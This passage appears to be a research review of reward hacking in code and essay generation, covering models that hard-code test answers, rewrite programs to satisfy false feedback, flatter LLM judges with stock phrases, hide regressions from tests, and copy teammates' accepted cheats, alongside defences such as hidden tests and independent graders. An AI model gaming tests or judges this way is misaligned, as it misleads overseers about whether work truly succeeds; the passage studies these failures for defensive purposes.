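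GRPO, the training method used here, strengthens the effect on hard problems. If 31 programs in a group of 32 crash and the last one prints "0", the last one gets an advantage of about 5.6. A fully correct program in its place would get the same advantage after GRPO's scaling.

The loss on Codeforces is large and appears in both runs, but the loss on LiveCodeBench is less certain. Two other pass-fail runs with the same settings, apparently on an earlier version of the training problems, scored 19.9% and 21.6%, which overlaps with the partial-credit results. Both partial-credit models did better than the untrained model, which solved 11%. With the untrained model as the base policy, neither run would be reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, even though the models learned a useless habit from the reward.

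The researchers also tried giving credit for passing only the public tests, and models learned to hard-code the answers to those tests. The researchers kept the pass-fail reward.

### Fitting code to the feedback

A model that revises its code can see which test failed, so it can change the program to satisfy that test and nothing else. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduced COBALT, measured this by giving models false feedback from the swapped public tests described earlier, which no correct program can pass. The models saw one failing public test per turn and could change only their programs. The paper then used correct hidden tests to measure accuracy on 184 problems.

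| Model | First program | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, single-turn training | 43.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, single-turn training and COBALT | 47.0% | 41.4% |
| The same, with false feedback in training | 47.7% | 50.5% |

With correct tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had kept improving from turn to turn. GPT-5's accuracy fluctuated, falling to 71.4% after one revision and returning to 79.7% after the next, because the model followed the latest feedback. It broke the program after a false test and repaired it after a correct one.

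Chen and colleagues counted a revision as gaming if the previous program had failed the false test just shown and the new one passed it along with all the correct public tests. Some of these new programs hard-coded the false answer, and others added a more general rule to fit it. For most models, the most common kind was a program that solved a different problem, which made up 40% to 70% of cases.

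In one of the problems, a shopper can steal items while the cashier is busy scanning others, and the program must find the least he has to pay. The model's program correctly charged full price when scanning took no time. After a false test that expected 0 in this case, the model removed that rule. The new program printed 0 for every input, which broke almost everything that had worked.

Training made such revisions more common. Qwen3-8B made 229 of them before any training and 855 after single-turn training and COBALT. For a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the count rose from 61 to 196. Accuracy rose far too little to explain these three- to fourfold increases, although a more accurate model does have more chances to meet the definition, which requires passing the correct public tests. Chen and colleagues suspect that models trained only with correct tests learn to follow feedback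 without checking it.

They addressed this by adding false feedback to the training data. They took saved episodes, ran the last program against swapped tests and replaced the real feedback with the false result, which required no new text from a model. For Qwen, this added 6,894 altered examples to 13,112 ordinary ones. Gaming revisions fell from 855 to 85, and those with hard-coded answers fell from 435 to 15. The Llama model improved less, from 196 to 119. Its accuracy held up for the first few revisions but after eight had fallen to 40.3%, below its starting level of 42.5%.

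The remedy changed Qwen's accuracy only slightly when the tests were correct. Its accuracy after eight revisions fell from 38.0% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench and rose from 56.9% to 58.5% on another set of problems. But the experiment used the same kind of false test in training and in evaluation, so the model may still follow other kinds of bad feedback.

Chen and colleagues also found in early trials that a plain pass-rate reward led models to keep writing partly correct programs. COBALT's main reward therefore has only four levels: 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for at least half, 0 for fewer than half and −0.1 for none. These wide steps also mean that a regression within one level loses little reward. If the best earlier version passed nine tests out of ten, a revision that passes only five earns 0.04 less than one that keeps all nine, and that difference comes from the separate term for improvement.

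### Revising to please a model judge

Essays and other open-ended answers have no tests to run, so a language model often scores them. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 both to revise 23 college application essays over five rounds and to score each version. Three people also rated each version, using the same rubric but without seeing the other versions.

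The judge gave the revised essays much higher scores than the human raters did, and the human scores fell in the last round. This happened without any change to the model's parameters. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay on its own, gave scores close to the human ratings. The gap between the first judge and the human raters was statistically significant only when the author and judge had seen the same number of earlier versions, and it was smaller with GPT-4. On GPT-3.5's essays, the judge and the human raters agreed strongly about improvement in only one of the rubric's four categories, grammar and punctuation.

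Later findings on revision without training are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested a six-round loop with no memory between rounds and found a real improvement of about 0.30 standard deviations. It ruled out judge-specific gains of 0.26 or more, but not smaller ones. This fits the earlier evidence that shared history makes the problem worse.

In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), revising patent drafts with a judge's feedback raised that judge's average score from 5.43 to 6.71, while revising without the feedback raised it to 6.33. The paper warns against reading the higher scores as professional approval. The judge rated the quality of the figures, for example, 2.61 points higher than patent attorneys did.

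Sometimes the judge's score measures one real quality but leaves out another. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) used a judge's feedback to revise clinical notes. The judge's completeness score rose in 176 of 183 cases, but the notes' overlap with the reference notes fell in 165. The judge rewarded listing every fact from the conversation, while the reference notes were more selective. The longer notes weren't necessarily worse, but if doctors preferred shorter ones, the judge's score would not have reflected that.

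Training against a judge can produce more extreme results, because it reinforces whatever the judge rewards. In one training run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model ended up writing only short openers such as "Solution". The judge rewarded these even though it had a reference solution to compare them with.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that received credit for stating that they were correct. They averaged 0.83 under the original rubric and 0.42 when the judge had to ignore such statements and quote evidence for each criterion, though some of the drop may come from stricter grading in general.

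### Hiding a regression from the tests

A regression penalty applies only to regressions that the tests detect. In the ten-test example, Revision B scores −1 when the penalty is 2 per broken test. If the agent could delete or weaken the two tests that B breaks, B would score 3, the same as Revision D, which passes everything. Hiding a broken test avoids the full penalty, so a heavier penalty also increases the gain from tampering.

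An agent can also hide a regression without changing the tests, by hard-coding the expected answers to the test inputs. The tests then keep passing even after the program's general behaviour has broken, so the regression count stays at zero.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how often recent models write code to pass a faulty test. Each programming problem had one such test, which an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the test as faulty. Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

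Single agents cheated far more often when the wording of the task came close to describing a pass-fail reward. When Vaid added one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

Seeing a successful cheat had an even larger effect. The next table shows the share of agents that cheated, depending on how many accepted cheats by teammates they could see.

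| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

A model refining its answer sees its own earlier versions. Vaid tested a similar situation by presenting the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 agents copied it. All 84 copied it when it was attributed to a teammate. A draft that cheats is therefore likely to lead to revisions that cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems in the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none.

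These rates are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary work, because every problem included a test that no correct program could pass. They also count code written to pass an incorrect test, not edits to the test files, so they aren't rates of test tampering.

### How well the defences work

Hidden tests make it harder to earn reward by fitting code to known cases. Nearly all the programs in which *X-Coder* found tricks failed every hidden test. Hidden tests also help measure the problem. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests combined those features as a real user would.

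Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure reward hacking, but it also includes honest mistakes, since features that work separately can fail together. A regression penalty based only on the visible tests would miss both.

Protecting the test files prevents an agent from deleting or rewriting a test, but it doesn't stop special-casing. The models that Chen and colleagues tested couldn't change the tests, and GPT-5 still made 879 revisions that satisfied a false test. None of the experiments discussed here compares the same agent with and without permission to edit its tests, so the benefit of protection alone is unknown.

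Isolating the agent more completely can lower its score substantially. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a self-improving system that had learned to exploit its evaluation reported 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases, but scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. Isolation didn't stop all the gaming, because the system also learned to begin each explanation with stock phrases that its judge scored more highly, which needed no tools and broke no rules.

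A pass-fail reward gives no credit to programs that merely run, and in *Agnostics* the models trained with one solved more problems. But it also creates a stronger incentive to game faulty tests. If one test in ten is wrong, adding a special case for that test raises an otherwise correct program's reward from 0 to 1 under a pass-fail reward, but only from 0.9 to 1 under a pass-rate reward. However, a pass-rate reward also favours some brute-force programs.

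An independent grader can catch many cheats. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, where it was nearly always marked as rejected. A low score may therefore not be enough to prevent cheating if the rejected version stays in the model's input.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before any cheat had been accepted. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning when the record showed that the earlier cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% when the record didn't show whether it had been.

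A grader also needs a way to judge an answer independently of how convincing it looks. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that judges without a reference answer rewarded plausible answers whether or not they were correct. Using stronger judges or several judges didn't remove the problem. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's, the rate at which it accepted wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. This works only for questions that the judge can answer itself, and an essay or a large software project has no single answer to compare against.

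A grader's agreement with human labels on a small sample is weak evidence that it is reliable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers tuned a judge on 15 cases until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 cases, it matched them 51.9% of the time.
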